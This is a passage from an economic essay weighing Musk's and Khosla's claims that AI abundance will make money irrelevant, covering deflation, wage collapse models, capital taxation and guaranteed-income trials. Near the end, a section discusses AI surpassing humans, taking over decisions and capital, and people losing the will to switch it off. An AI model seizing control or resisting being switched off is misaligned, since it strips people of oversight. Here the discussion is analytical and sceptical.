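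Human attention is similarly limited. A robot may become a better cook or nurse than any person, but people who want a particular singer at their wedding still have to compete for that singer's time.

Energy and materials are different, because robots can increase the supply by digging mines and installing solar panels. But robots and AI also use enormous quantities of both. Musk told Minton Beddoes that AI is limited by whichever input is scarcest. Outside China, he said, that is now electricity, because factories are making AI chips faster than new power is coming online. He wants to solve this by putting data centres in orbit, after which he expects chips to be the constraint again. If he is right, one shortage will follow another, and companies will need to know which inputs are worth paying more for.

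Musk has suggested using energy as a currency, an idea that also appears in Asia Business Daily's *AI and Robots Will Cause Deflation, Solve US Debt Crisis*, but a currency that measures value in energy would still be money.

A society can ration scarce things without prices, through queues, lotteries, official decisions or personal connections. Soviet shops kept many prices low, and customers queued for hours or befriended shop assistants. Money mattered less there than in the West, even though goods were scarce.

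The Mises Institute, an American organization that promotes the free-market economics of the Austrian School, makes a more fundamental objection. Its *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* argues that money becomes more necessary as production becomes more complex, because businesses need it for "economic calculation". Suppose a tonne of copper could go into a data centre, a hospital or a thousand robots. Prices let bidders compare those uses in a single unit. Without prices, somebody would have to rank every possible use of every material.

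Musk could answer that an AI cleverer than all of humanity could do the ranking, and perhaps it could. But any planner trying to get the most out of limited resources needs to know how much more it could achieve with an extra tonne of copper. Mathematicians call such values shadow prices, and the planning calculation produces them whether or not anybody pays them. The best case for Musk's claim is that households in an economy like this might never handle money. They would still face limits on how much copper, land and electricity they could use, and a limit they could divide among different goods as they liked would be very close to a budget.

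### Musk's deflation argument in numbers

Musk has often predicted deflation, which is a separate claim from his prediction that money won't matter. In late 2025 he said deflation would come because the money supply could not keep up with output, Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 he wrote that AI and robots would outproduce any increase in the money supply, "so there will not be inflation". He pinned the post on his X account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. He has also told a podcast that significant deflation could come within three years, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*.

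This is a version of an old idea in economics, which textbooks write as the quantity equation:

MV = PY

M is the amount of money, counting cash and bank deposits. V is its velocity, the number of times a year that an average dollar buys something newly produced. P is the general level of prices, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services adjusted for price changes. MV and PY are two ways of adding up a year's spending. In the United States, roughly $23 trillion changes hands in this way about 1.4 times a year, which gives an economy of about $32 trillion.

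V is defined as total spending divided by M, so the equation is always true. Using it to forecast prices requires an assumption about how V will change. Musk's definition of inflation as the ratio of money to goods is right if V stays constant.

Musk's example was a 1,000% rise in output, which means eleven times as much as now. He gave no time span and no figure for the money supply. Suppose the rise takes ten years, to fit his date of 2036, and the government increases the money supply fivefold in that time. If the velocity of money (V) stays constant, prices fall to 5/11, or about 45%, of their present level.

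| | After ten years | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output (Y) | 11 times today's | +27% |
| Money (M) | 5 times today's | +17.5% |
| Velocity (V) | unchanged | 0% |
| Prices (P) | 0.45 times today's | −7.6% |
| Total spending (PY) | 5 times today's | +17.5% |

On these assumptions, Musk is right that his cheques would not cause inflation. If the government gave all the new money to the public, each American would get about $11,600 in the first year and nearly $50,000 in the tenth. By then, each dollar would buy more than twice what it buys now. Khosla's taxes, even at $1 trillion a year, would raise $2,900 per American.

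But new money can fund these cheques without raising prices only while output keeps growing. Once output stops rising, even at eleven times today's level, increasing the money supply by another 17.5% will raise prices by 17.5%. The government would then have to fund the universal high income from taxes or borrowing, like any other spending. Musk expects taxation to become somewhat irrelevant, but it would matter most after the boom ended.

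The example also shows that money would still matter a lot. People would spend five times as many dollars as they do now, at prices a bit under half of today's. The Mises Institute asks why the government would need to send anyone cheques if money didn't matter, and suggests that Musk must intend them only for the transition. If so, they should be unnecessary by 2036, but in this example they are largest in that year.

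American output has risen by 1,000% before, to about eleven times its 1947 level, but the increase took nearly 80 years. The population more than doubled in that time, so output per person rose less than fivefold. Most people now have many things that only the rich had in 1947, and some that nobody had, yet money has not become less important to them. Prices rose about fifteenfold instead of falling, because total spending grew much faster than output.

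Musk might say that the 1,000% figure was only an illustration. NDTV reports that he expects output to end up several orders of magnitude above today's. Even a thousandfold increase by 2036 would require the economy to double every year.

### When velocity changes

Conservative and libertarian critics say Musk's formula is too simple. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* criticizes it for reducing prices to a ratio of goods to money. The Mises Institute points out that it omits how much money people want to hold. When people want to hold more, they spend each dollar less often, and velocity (V) falls. In the spring of 2020, for example, American velocity dropped from about 1.4 to 1.1 within months.

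In Musk's boom, V could move either way. If prices fall by 7.6% a year, cash gains about 8% in purchasing power every year, which gives people a reason to delay spending it and would lower V. If V fell by a third over the ten years, prices would drop by 70% instead of 55%. But shares in robot companies might return far more than 8%, and people would then hold as little cash as they could, which would raise V. V would have to rise to 2.2 times its present level to cancel the deflation completely.

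V would rise if enough people believed Musk's prediction. Suppose everyone knew that dollars would be useless at the end of 2036. Nobody would want to hold any in December, so sellers would be reluctant to accept them in November, and careful people would spend theirs in October or long before. They would buy things that would stay scarce, such as land, and prices would rise. Deflation is different from money becoming worthless, because it makes each dollar more valuable.

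Musk's advice not to save for retirement has the same problem. Saving would be pointless if money disappeared, but during deflation it would be one of the easiest ways to get richer. In the worked example, $1,000 kept in cash for ten years would buy what $2,200 buys now.

### What a central bank would do

Deflation on this scale would also happen only if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, allowed it. The Fed aims for 2% inflation. With output growing 27% a year, it could meet that target by letting the money supply grow about 30% a year, or a little over thirteenfold in a decade. Musk says nobody could create money that fast. But he also told Minton Beddoes that the government creates money by changing a database, and changing a database is much easier than building robots.

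It is harder than he makes it sound, though. The Treasury cannot issue money to pay for its cheques. It borrows by selling bonds, and the Fed decides whether to buy them. The Fed can also struggle to raise prices by cutting interest rates once they are near zero, as Japan's central bank found over many years. Cheques to the public are then one of the standard remedies. Musk has recommended them for this reason, warning of "massive disinflation" unless the government issues dollars to people. His warning is the headline of a Henry George School comment, Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?* The advice is sensible for a country where robots have already made goods cheap and plentiful.

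It would be bad advice before then. If the government raised the money supply by 17.5% next year and output grew by only 3%, prices would rise by about 14%, assuming the velocity of money stayed constant. Spending can rise faster than output because people can spend a cheque the day it arrives, while a robot factory takes years to build.

### How AI raised prices in 2026

Nobody has tried the cheques Musk proposes, but AI companies have been spending heavily in expectation of future output, and so far this has pushed prices up.

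Early in 2026 Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated in January to lead the Fed, argued that AI would expand output enough to allow lower interest rates without higher inflation. In February Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in a speech that strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down to the target (Federal Reserve, 2026). But when the University of Chicago's Clark Center surveyed 45 economists, almost 60% expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral interest rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy) by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to a report that the American Action Forum quoted.

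In a speech in May, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) explained why the timing matters. Higher productivity has two opposing effects on inflation. It makes goods cheaper to produce, but it also leads people to expect higher incomes, so they spend and invest more now. If the productivity gain looks temporary, the lower costs usually have the larger effect and inflation falls. If it looks lasting, the extra spending can have the larger effect, and inflation and interest rates may rise.

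Musalem compared the promise of AI to what economists call a news shock. Share prices rise on the news, companies build data centres, and richer shareholders spend more before AI has done much to increase the supply of goods. His staff put the chance that the United States was already in a period of high productivity growth at 25%. He wanted the Fed to fight inflation now and cut rates later if productivity growth picked up.

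Events since then have supported him. In July, Americans were paying more for laptops and electricity, according to the Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, and that data centres had sharply raised demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Robots would also need these inputs.

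At the Fed's October meeting, several officials said that price pressure had spread beyond the industries that data centres directly affect. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, thinks AI investment is indirectly raising the prices of services too, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026). In *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Paul Donovan, an economist at the bank UBS, who called AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Donovan thinks the Fed could offset it only by bringing the rest of the economy close to recession.

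Warsh, now the Fed's chair, has changed his emphasis. He still expects AI to make the country richer, but in October he said it was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" first, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026) reports that Jefferson was blunter in November. He said AI was raising inflation and any help from productivity would come only "in the future", but gave no date.

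None of this refutes Musk, who was talking about an economy with vast numbers of robots. But his three-year estimate for deflation looks doubtful when the Fed is raising interest rates to bring inflation down. The 1990s are the best recent example of the effect he has in mind. Computers raised productivity, and core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from around 3% towards 2%. Musalem points out that the Fed kept its interest rate above 5% during this period, and that cheap commodities, expanding trade and lower military spending also helped reduce inflation.

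Musk also expects interest rates to drift towards zero, according to the Miami Herald. Jefferson thinks permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates even if inflation fell, because companies would want to borrow more to invest. This may have started already. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September list heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure among the reasons market commentators gave for higher government bond yields.

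In the simplest textbook model, interest rates after inflation rise about one for one with expected growth in consumption. At 27% growth, with prices falling by 7.6% a year, lenders would want around 17% interest. Musalem mentions one way AI could instead push rates down, by taking work away from people and increasing inequality. Near-zero rates would therefore fit the future Musk's critics fear better than the one he describes.

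### Cheap on average

Even if the general price level does fall, some prices may rise. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, usually with the example of a string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece by Beethoven as they did in 1800, while a factory worker now produces many times as much. Factory wages rise with productivity, and musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will leave for better-paid work. So the cost of a concert rises even though the concert hasn't changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Since 2000, American television prices have fallen by more than 90%, after adjusting for quality, while hospital prices have more than tripled.

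A household might spend $60 of every $100 on things that robots will be able to make and $40 on rent and care. If robots cut the price of the first group by 90% while rent and care go up by 50%, the $60 falls to $6 and the $40 rises to $60. The household can then buy everything it bought before for $66, about a third less, but rent and care take 91% of that spending. The family would probably think of itself as struggling with expensive housing, even though its overall cost of living had fallen.

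The same mechanism slows down growth. Musalem notes that when one industry becomes very productive and its prices fall, workers and money tend to shift to complementary industries, which may be less productive. Further cuts in the price of the robots' goods could save the household only another $6. That is a problem for an economy that is supposed to grow by 27% a year for ten years.

Baumol's explanation relies on workers being able to leave for better-paid jobs. If AI takes most other jobs, as Musk and Khosla expect, carers will lose their bargaining power, and millions of people may compete to join them. Human care could then become cheap, but carers would earn less. If people are willing to let robots look after them, the price of care could fall much further. Land would still be expensive in either case, because its price rises when people have more money left over to bid for it.

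### People who owe money

Falling prices hurt people in debt. A borrower owes a fixed number of dollars, so when each dollar buys more, she has to give up more to repay it. In Musk's example, a $300,000 debt would, after ten years, be worth what $660,000 buys now. Deflation also increases the real value of the national debt, as Fortune (2026) pointed out after Musk said that only AI and robots could solve the debt crisis.

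That is correct but incomplete, because borrowers repay their debts from their income in dollars. In the example, total spending rises fivefold. If incomes and tax revenue rise with it, both the household and the Treasury will find their debts easier to carry, whatever happens to prices. The national debt, more than $38 trillion, would fall from about 120% of a year's output to less than 25%.

Khosla's version of deflation is more dangerous for borrowers, because he expects most wages to disappear as prices fall. He described "a hugely deflationary economy" in an interview with Fortune (2026), but it doesn't worry him because people could consume more on much smaller incomes. He may well be right about people without debts. If their income fell by 70% and prices fell by 90%, they could buy three times as much.

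Mortgage payments don't shrink with prices, though. A couple who earn $100,000 and pay $2,000 a month on a 30-year loan they took out in 2026 spend 24% of their income on it. Khosla thinks an income of $30,000 or $10,000 will be enough to live well on by 2040. On $30,000, the same payments would take 80% of the couple's income. On $10,000, they would be more than twice the couple's income, however cheap food and medicine had become. The couple might also be unable to sell the house for enough to clear the loan if robots could build another like it for a tenth of the cost.

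Many households would be in the same trouble at once. In 1933 the economist Irving Fisher described how borrowers who sell their possessions to pay off debts can push prices down further, which makes the remaining debts harder to repay and forces more people to sell. Khosla's abundance would not prevent this by itself. The government could cancel or rewrite debts, or keep people's dollar incomes up. Musk's cheques would do the latter, but Khosla's $1,000 rebate would not, so Musk's plan is better on this point, provided that the output exists by the time people spend the money.

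### What Musk wants money for

In *The billionaire who did away with money*, published on the website of a Marxist journal, the Italian political economists Riccardo Bellofiore and Giovanna Vertova (2026) attack Musk's claim from the left. They think he understands the physical limits on AI well, and they agree that a government with its own currency doesn't have to find money before it can spend it. But they argue that he "confuses the ability to produce with the right to access". They write that the world already grows enough food for everyone, yet people still starve because what reaches them depends on money, property, war, patents and borders.

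Musk could reply that food is still too expensive for the poorest people, and that making it nearly free would save many of them, which it surely would. But cheap production wouldn't help people when a war keeps food from reaching them, and a patent can keep the price of a medicine high no matter how little the medicine costs to make.

Bellofiore and Vertova's better argument responds to Musk's remark that his wealth really gives him only control over the direction of his companies for a while. They compare him to a king who says the crown gives him almost nothing, "just the ability to reign". They argue that money matters "because it commands", letting its owner decide what gets built and therefore what other people's future will look like.

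This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the theory that people want money only for food, housing, transport and entertainment. Musk could already afford as much of those as he could use decades ago. He has kept accumulating shares because they let him decide what Tesla and SpaceX do, including whether to spend money on Mars that other shareholders might prefer to keep. Robots can't make this kind of control abundant, because if two people want SpaceX to do different things, at least one of them won't get what they want.

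Musk answers that such control won't matter once AI is in charge. That might be true, but it has nothing to do with abundance. Even if goods were still scarce, money would no longer give people control, because humans would no longer control anything.

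## Who would receive the income, and who would decide

Most households live on wages, so their share of any abundance depends on what employers would still pay them once machines could do every job. Several economists have modeled such an economy, and they mostly agree that output would grow quickly and that nearly all the income would eventually go to the owners of the machines. The owners could afford to share it, but it is much less clear that anyone could force them to.

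### Why wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), presents one of the fullest models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh break all work into small tasks, such as adding up a column of numbers or noticing that a student looks confused. The tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks, and people keep the rest.

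The tasks also depend on one another. An airport with perfect automatic baggage handling still can't open without air traffic controllers. Automation therefore has two opposite effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of whatever only people can do. But it sends displaced workers into the remaining human tasks, where they compete and push wages down.

Korinek and Suh prove that, for a fixed amount of capital, wages first rise and then fall. The table applies their formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and moderately interdependent tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output and wages without any automation equal 1.

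| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

As machines go from doing 70% of tasks to 90%, output rises by about half and wages fall by three-quarters. Wages collapse beyond 91%, because so few human-only tasks remain that some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and employers will pay them only what a machine would cost.

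Investment can support wages for a while, because having more machines per worker makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation continues at roughly its historical pace, output grows by about 2% a year and wages more or less keep up. If machines can do every task after 20 years, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages rise only slightly before they collapse. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases, workers in the model end up with a little over a third of their original wage. The range of 5 to 20 years comes from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

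In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but some remain with humans, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse too, then start growing again after about nine years. The results vary so much that Korinek's summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), recommends economic policy that can adapt as events unfold.

The fixed supply of land and minerals makes the outlook for workers worse. If a tenth of output goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about ten years, even at the historical pace of automation. AI that does research could help, because faster technical progress would raise the value of everyone's work, even after wages had collapsed.

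A government could also protect wages by slowing automation or by reserving some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. Korinek and Suh find that this works and sacrifices little output at first, but that the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Political decisions would then be keeping wages up by preventing abundance, which is one of the two outcomes Khosla worries about.

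The model greatly simplifies the economy by assuming that a single household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household therefore gains far more as an owner than it loses as a worker. Real workers would be in trouble only if someone else owned the machines.

### Earning what a machine would cost

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is clearer about what would set wages in the long run. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, which likely includes energy production. Other work is "supplementary", and his suggested examples are hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work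 alongside them.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Workers would be paid what the computing power to replace them costs. An accountant whose work a machine could do with $20,000 of computing a year would earn $20,000. Wages wouldn't fall to zero, because computing always has other uses. But computing power would keep growing while the amount needed to replace all human work stayed the same, so wages would stop rising with output. When the economy had nine times as much computing power as it would take to replace all human work, workers would get 10% of the income, and their share would keep shrinking towards zero.

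Replacing people with machines may take a lot of computers. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's total computing power equals that of between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. The true figure could be far lower, because machines do some tasks, such as arithmetic, with a tiny fraction of the computing a brain uses.

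Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that it is possible that machines will never take over most human work because it isn't important enough. This is only partly reassuring, because people in these supplementary jobs would earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If they earned more, employers would buy the computing.

Restrepo also argues that AI can't make workers as a group poorer than they would be in an economy with no computing at all. They could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before, so employers outside it would have to pay them at least as much. This is compatible with the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh predict. In the table above, the wage falls by almost 80% from its peak but ends at 1.0, where it began. Today's workers already live in a partly automated economy, so their wages could fall from the current level without contradicting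 Restrepo's argument.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation, and they point out that growth needs scarce materials as well as computing. Restrepo accepts that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, but he expects AI to increase the supply of both.

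Thompson and colleagues also objected that AGI might be a long way off, partly because the best AI had scored only 16% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. Later models have scored far higher, so this objection is now weaker.

### Who owns the machines

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich pull further ahead with each generation because they save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel write that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers, so as the rich accumulated more of it, each extra machine earned less and each worker became more valuable. Full automation would end this, because robots could build and operate other robots.

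American wealth is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The richest 1% hold 54% of the public company shares that households own, and the poorer half of the population holds 1%. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (complete inequality), is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest it could be around 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

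Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines. Khosla thinks the poorer half of the world has the most to gain from AI, mainly because it would bring nearly free doctors and tutors to people who have none. That may well happen, but people in Bangladesh can't tax the owners of American data centres the way American voters can.

Critics have questioned the argument's premises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, notes that it assumes a stable world in which people keep their wealth and pass it on. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is the only remedy.

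The best reason to expect labour's share to hold up is that people want some things from other people, such as a concert by human musicians. Trammell himself examined this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers who value their first machine-made goods ten times as much as their first human performances, but eventually have enough of either. Human work gets 9% of all spending by his formula if each person has one unit of both. It gets 52% with five units of machine-made goods per person and 99% with ten, because people who already have that many goods will pay very little for more.

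Trammell still expects the share to fall. Land and patented products would stay scarce too, and governments and companies might spend without limit on armies or lawsuits to beat their rivals. People also have only so many hours, so an evening with a human band would mean giving up whatever spectacular entertainment machines could produce. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American GDP. Even if they grew enormously, a few stars might take most of the money, so human performance looks like a poor replacement for most people's wages.

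### What sharing would cost

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. AI then triples output to 300 but cuts workers' share to 10%. Wages fall to 30 and capital income rises to 270.

| | Before AI | No sharing | 11% tax on capital income | 56% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 270 | 240 | 120 |

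An 11% tax would give workers back all the income they had lost and leave the owners with six times their old income. A tax of about 56% would leave both groups with three times their old income, in line with the growth in output.

Governments also have to pay for public services, but this changes the rates less than one might expect. Suppose services cost 25 at first and taxes on wages cover 19 of that, about the proportion in the US federal budget. If the government then taxed only capital, it would need a rate of about 13% to keep take-home pay and services at their old levels, and about 62% to triple both.

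Sharing is affordable by this arithmetic, but that assumes the tax has no effect on output. Trammell and Patel argue that taxing capital would do more damage in an automated economy than it does now, because growth would depend on how much people saved and invested. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, an 11% tax would slow growth from 18% a year to about 16%, and a 56% tax would slow it to about 7%. If those growth rates lasted, workers would receive more from the smaller tax than from the larger one after about 18 years.

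A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid this problem because it doesn't penalize saving. But Trammell and Patel point out that it would let ownership keep concentrating, which matters if owners can turn their wealth into political power.

Capital can also move abroad. If one country raises its tax, an investor with equal holdings there and in another country can put all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about a decade, but at a 100% return this would take no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a common tax, though they admit that a country that refused might attract enough capital to outgrow all the others. Land and other natural resources can't move, but they earn only about 5% of world income. That is 15 in the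 example, so taxing away all of it would replace only half of what workers had lost.

These difficulties are much greater at 56% than at 11%. A modest tax could probably prevent AI from making workers poorer on average, even without much international cooperation. Giving them a full share of the growth would be far more ambitious. Neither rate would do much for people who had lost their whole wage unless the payments went mainly to them.

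### Why owners would agree to pay

Owners would rather avoid even an 11% tax. They have accepted much higher taxes in the past, partly because they needed workers.

Daron Acemoglu, the economist who dared Musk to pledge his fortune, developed a well-known version of this idea with James Robinson. As Trammell and Patel summarize it, democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize. On this view, elites shared power and income because refusing would have left them worse off.

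Full automation could change that calculation. In the old economy of the example, a general strike would stop production and the owners would lose their whole 40, so they would be better off giving up 10 to prevent it. Restrepo describes an automated economy in which human and machine work add together, and he ends his paper by saying that in such a world "we would not be missed". A strike there would reduce output by 30, exactly what the workers would have earned, and the owners would still get their 270.

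People have leverage besides strikes, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, deals with how they might lose that too. One of the paper's authors outlined the argument in a comment on the essay by Trammell and Patel. States now depend on human officials to think and on soldiers and police to enforce decisions, and people can revolt or vote a government out. The commenter expects states to become less dependent on people in all these respects at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls. For example, a general with robots would not have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on their neighbours.

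Governments also need their citizens' money. If most of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, it has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. If most of it came from a handful of AI companies, the government would have more reason to please the companies. (The closest existing comparison is with states that live on oil.)

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) offers "a map to maintaining human economic relevance". Trammell and Patel think that steering technology to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless. If wages kept rising, replacing workers would become more and more profitable, and eventually somebody would do it.

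They suggest that people whose work nobody needs could still have power because of the damage they can do. For example, AI may let many more people make biological weapons, and a society might find a safer way to give everyone a comparable say. The commenter replies that such weapons would threaten people more than they would threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared its citizens for this reason would also want to watch them more closely or have fewer of them. The commenter's argument seems stronger.

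Still, the theory is more convincing about how workers won the vote than about what happens to people who already have it. Pensioners can't strike, yet governments in rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. They vote in large numbers, and most people think retired people have earned their pensions. A population without jobs could be in a similar position as long as elections decided who governed.

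### Voters, competition and Khosla's reply

Khosla responds to the fear of a small elite by arguing that voters can change the rules of capitalism. Trammell and Patel, though pessimistic about inequality, offer some support for this, since they think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Most people would also gain from redistribution because they own few shares.

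Khosla also expects many competing AIs, including a personal one for every citizen that would protect its owner from manipulation by companies. He thinks this variety makes a single despotic AI far-fetched. Having many AIs would presumably also make it harder for one company to dictate to a government.

Competition between AI companies would not keep wages up. The models in Korinek and Suh and in Restrepo assume perfect competition, and labour's share of income can still collapse in them. Competition would reduce unusually high profits, and Korinek and Suh expect the returns on computing to fall to ordinary levels once there is enough of it. That would help customers and limit how much any one company could take, but the income would still go to owners of capital, and rival companies would share an interest in keeping taxes on capital low. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders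 of AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even receive what their work was worth.

Khosla acknowledges that technology chief executives could gain unprecedented influence over jobs and the distribution of wealth, and that their platforms might in some ways outgrow governments. He fears them less than Xi Jinping because they depend on users, customers and shareholders. That is a fair point about the present, but people without an income would have little power as customers, and half of Americans own hardly any shares, so those who most needed to put pressure on the executives would be least able to do so.

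If workers do lose bargaining power as machines take over their work, they should settle the rules early, while employers and governments still need workers. Khosla recommended the opposite in his essay, calling for "no regulation before its time". His newer tax plan, with start dates of 2028 and 2030, better fits the argument for acting early.

### If people are no longer in charge

Khosla's condition assumes that human politics will still decide things in 2036, but Musk thinks it probably won't. In the full interview with The Economist, he said that if AI surpasses people by far more than people surpass chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees being in charge. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once said people would at best be the AI's pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy.

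If Musk is right, it would make little difference in 2036 whether voters wanted to share the abundance. Khosla would have to revise his warning to say that money won't matter only if the AI permits it. Owning the machines might not help people either. The commenter on the essay by Trammell and Patel expects AIs to end up with nearly all the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than any human owner.

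People's standard of living would then depend on the AI's goals. Musk told The Economist that a curious, truth-seeking AI would probably look after humanity. Asked whether he still saw a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, he gave no figure but said the risk was not zero. His plan for a universal high income assumes that people are in control, since he wants the US Treasury to send the cheques. The plan makes sense for the years before 2036, but by his own forecast the Treasury would probably not be making such decisions after that.

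Khosla believes that people "will retain the power to revoke AI's decision-making privileges". He also argues that many different AIs are unlikely to turn on humanity all at once.

His own fear of China makes this power hard to use. A country that took decisions away from its AI would risk falling behind one that did not. Holding back would also mean losing more output over time, up to almost the whole output of the economy in the simulation by Korinek and Suh. People could keep the legal right to switch the machines off but never be willing to use it.

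Musk's chimpanzee comparison is not conclusive either. People design AI and control its electricity supply, while chimpanzees have no comparable influence over people. People also often obey leaders who are less intelligent than they are, although no leader has faced a gap as wide as the one Musk predicts. He may be right that people will lose control, but AI's greater intelligence alone is not enough to show that this will happen within ten years. Even on his timetable, people would set the rules on ownership and tax for most of that time, and Khosla's condition would apply until they lost control.

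## What cash payments and public wealth funds have done

Musk wants the Treasury to send everyone cheques, and Khosla wants a public fund like Norway's. Charities and governments have tried smaller versions of both. Researchers have given thousands of people regular cash and studied how they used it, and Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth every year since 1982. During the pandemic, the US government came close to Musk's version by sending cheques to most of the country.

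### A thousand dollars a month for three years

American cities and charities have run more than 250 cash pilots over the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). Corinth and Mayhew (2026) started from a list of 181 in their review for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Many pilots are small. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) compared 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years with 200 people who did not. With groups of that size, researchers can easily miss a real effect or mistake luck for one.

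OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, organised a much bigger trial. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 received $50. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income before the trial was about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%. Recipients could spend the money on anything and didn't have to answer the researchers' surveys to keep receiving it, but nearly all of them did answer.

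Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared people who received $12,000 a year with a control group that received $600. They found that recipients of the larger payments worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,800 a year lower. For every extra dollar of payments, the household's other income fell by 29 cents. A typical household therefore got $11,400 more in payments than a control household but about $3,300 less from other sources, which left it roughly $8,100 a year better off.

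People spent most of the freed time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues looked hard but found very little evidence that recipients used the money to hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business, as supporters of basic income often hope. Spells out of work lasted about three and a half weeks longer, but the jobs people took were no better. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to do it. Some younger recipients may have studied more.

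Recipients spent nearly all the money, mostly on everyday goods and services. They also felt better, but only in the first year. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that stress and access to enough food also improved only in that year, which overlapped with the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 a month may have been unusually welcome. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more, but neither their physical health nor their children's improved. This disappointed people who had expected that easing money worries would reduce chronic stress and so improve health. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* traces that argument to earlier, less rigorous experiments.

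A German trial with results published in 2025 was more encouraging. A charity paid 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years, and economists at the research institute DIW Berlin found that the recipients worked about as many hours as the control group and were more satisfied with their lives. But the American result deserves more weight, because the German trial had about an eighth as many recipients as OpenResearch's, and none of them lived with a partner who might have cut back their hours too.

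### Finland and Kenya

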